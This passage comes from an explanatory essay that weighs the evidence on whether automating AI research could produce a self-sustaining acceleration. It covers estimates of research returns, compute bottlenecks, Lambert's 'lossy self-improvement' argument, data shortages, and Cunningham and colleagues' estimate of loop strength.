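Researchers can estimate r before any automation by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

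A cruder comparison gave a value of about 4, since the typical family of algorithms in computer science has improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States grew by about 7%. Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to a range of about 1 to 4, because post-training brings further gains and efficiency figures miss new capabilities. This progress came while computing power was growing, so they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They put the chance of an accelerating loop in that world at 30 to 60%.

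That range includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle the question, and the adjustments used to produce it are mostly based on judgement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, covering three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns alone would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models highly simplified.

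These numbers are also hard to apply to training algorithms alone, because Eth and Davidson count better training data as part of software. In the 2026 experiment that paired old and new recipes with old and new text, the recipes supplied only about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If r were 1.2 for all software and only a third of the doublings came from algorithms, r would be 0.4 for algorithms alone, and each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last. The experiment was small and missed the gains that grow with scale, so that fraction is only illustrative. Still, a loop that improved only algorithms could easily slow down even if one that improved both algorithms and data would speed up.

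### Can researchers replace experiments?

In the toy example, more researchers always produce more research. In reality they need processors to test their ideas, and a fixed supply of processors could hold them up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. With equal weights for the two, their formula for research effort is

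effort = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose research compute and labour both start at 1, and labour increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research effort grows 30-fold. If it is one half, effort less than doubles, no matter how much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per person. Their estimate of σ = 2.58 implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

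Another version of the estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computation got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically compatible with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

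The two results lead to opposite conclusions. If the true value is above 1, fixed compute would not necessarily stop the loop, and the outcome depends on r. If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu think it is implausible that improvements get easier to find, because even a constant number of human researchers would then make ever faster progress.

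Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the version with large experiments more, because that calculation also uses training compute to explain research compute. The same numbers then appear on both sides of the equation, so the estimate mostly reflects changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied.

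Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed compute might not matter so much. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs, careful agents could catch bugs that would waste a run, and research could shift towards prompts and scaffolding, which need less compute to test. Large runs may also be partly unnecessary, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

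Reducing the compute needed for training helps less than it seems to if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest model. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain increases effective compute equally for experiments and for the largest model, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. Better extrapolation from small runs would help more. But in the MLS-Bench pretraining tasks, most agents did worse when they had to plan tests at several model sizes themselves, so they seem to lack this skill so far.

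Training time could also slow the loop, because a large model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. This would leave less of each gain for making models better, so it would delay an acceleration even if it didn't prevent one.

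### Gains that wait for more compute

Fixed hardware causes a further problem if, as in the past, the largest algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, show this with two formulas. The usual one is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. A better algorithm then always helps. Their extreme alternative is

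C = min(A, T) · T

in which an algorithm helps only as far as there is enough compute to exploit it. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 changes nothing.

They also suggest why the past could be a poor guide here. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing and they had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, people or agents might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. When Kim and colleagues similarly held the amount of text fixed, they found ways to get several times more out of it, although these used a lot of extra compute.

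Eth and Davidson raise the opposite possibility, that each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy improvements, and that these would run out if the scale stayed fixed. Nobody has run an experiment that could decide between the two views, such as having agents search for algorithms over many generations at one fixed budget.

### Low branches and lost gains

The returns model allows for ideas getting harder to find, but its estimates of r are based on the work of human researchers, and agents may run out of ideas sooner. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, such agents have mostly found the easy improvements, the equivalent of low-hanging fruit.

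METR's NanoGPT experiment fits this pattern. Agents found some savings at little cost, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people continued to make progress with larger budgets. Harder improvements are slow work for people too. The Decoder reports that the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

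Whether better training algorithms compound depends on whether each new model can find improvements that its predecessor could not. A model that only found the same improvements faster would run out of them sooner and then stop. The ability to find harder improvements does seem to grow somewhat, since METR confirmed a gain by Opus 4.8 and none by Opus 4.1. But most of Opus 4.8's changes only adjusted settings, so it may just have been more thorough.

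The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a broader case against compounding in his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI systems are now central to building their successors, but he expects friction to use up so much of each gain that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert's main example is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a loss, while a leading general model has to do well on many measures at once. Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can organize 30 to 40, and hardly anyone could think up 300 to 400 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. A company's leaders have to decide which projects get computing power worth billions of dollars, and Lambert doubts they would set it aside for AI systems to run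 experiments on their own.

The evidence supports Lambert's first point fairly well. In ParetoRSI-Gym, agents often made a model worse at mathematics while trying to improve it in five subjects at once. The limit on parallel agents comes partly from the people who manage them, so it would matter less if agents could organize their own work. Lambert expects the models to run into the same problem, but nine agents with a shared forum needed about half as many experiments as a single agent to reach the same loss.

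Lambert also invokes the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that progress in understanding intelligence gets harder the further it goes. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with a study that found patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900, but this is weak evidence because patents differ enormously in value. Lambert doesn't estimate how large the losses from friction are, and a loop can lose part of every gain and still accelerate. In the returns model, friction lowers r, but the loop slows down only if r falls below 1.

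### Can a model learn research without more data?

In July 2026, Transformer reported on a dispute over whether a shortage of data would slow the loop even if agents became good at designing algorithms. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thinks it would. AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. In Reed's view, even much more efficient learning wouldn't help, because models can't learn from data that don't exist.

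Reed thinks creating such data would take months or years. His example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained their work, a developer might need months of recordings to start. The first attempt to train on them would probably fail, and learning how to use this kind of data would take more time. Many small delays like these could add several years to the process.

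Tom Davidson, who helped develop the returns model, expects a better learning algorithm to remove most of the need for such data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. Davidson thinks automated researchers could quickly find a similarly efficient algorithm. Models could then learn mostly in digital environments and use a little real-world data to check that the learning carries over. He also told Transformer that the market economy would find a way around the data bottleneck.

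The driving example exaggerates what an algorithm can do, because a teenager has spent over 15 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Driving is also easy to practise. An efficient learner needs fewer examples of good research judgement, but it still needs some way to find out which judgements were good. More importantly, Davidson's argument assumes that automated researchers can invent the new algorithm before they have the data Reed says they lack. Reed thinks such researchers would be worst at inventing new approaches to learning. The published experiments support him for now, because agents in them have mostly tuned existing methods or combined known ones.

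Reed's argument also has a gap, since automated researchers could speed up work on data as well as algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI systems could help design training environments and that post-training data may be much easier to expand than the stock of web text. In AutoDataBench, an agent with enough time made usable training tasks for less than $13 each. Agents' experiments also produce records of what they tried and how it turned out, which is the kind of data on research judgement that Reed says is missing.

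Automation would help least where feedback is slow. An agent can test a change to a small model within minutes, but may have to wait months to learn whether a decision about a large model was right. According to Transformer, both sides broadly agree that the field still needs new discoveries and disagree mainly about how long those would take.

### A loop about half as strong as it needs to be

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate how strong the loop is today. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while all inputs from outside, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort that produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

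(return to research) × (research effort from capability) × (capability from efficiency) > 1

Each of the three factors is an elasticity, which measures by what percentage one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

The return to research is essentially Eth and Davidson's r. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, measured by staff and chips, have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 points, or 6.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, each extra point must increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

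To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points comes to 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%, per point. Because this is less than 15%, they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

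Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Every 1% gain in efficiency therefore leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. While other inputs keep growing, progress would eventually settle at roughly 2.3 times the speed it would have without the feedback. If people and chips then stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow down.

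In Eth and Davidson's model, AI systems do all the research, so research effort grows in proportion to efficiency and the last two factors multiply to 1. The outcome then depends only on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put exactly on the dividing line.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses for all of training, while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point. The loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

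The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and that human labour is only part of what research needs. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as in an estimate they cite for AI model development, making people 9% more productive adds only about 3% to research effort. The calculation also combines Opus 4.8's index score with productivity estimates for a different model, Mythos Preview.

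An average can also hide a recent rise. If staff had become twice as productive over the first 12 points and twice as productive again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing. Staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold on average over all 16 points. Anthropic employees reported a gain of that size in October, but for a more capable model and only in informal polls.

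Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief if agents can improve only some parts of training. Suppose half the compute goes to a process that agents can make more efficient, and half to one that they can't. Eliminating the first half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking success takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and less with architectures, which take more to test. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which can pay for more chips and data. An AI company might therefore overcome these bottlenecks without better algorithms, though probably more slowly.

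In a METR (2026) note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. The paper asks laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, and to measure efficiency gains at several training scales. It also suggests an easy way to investigate the compute bottleneck, which is to have research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.
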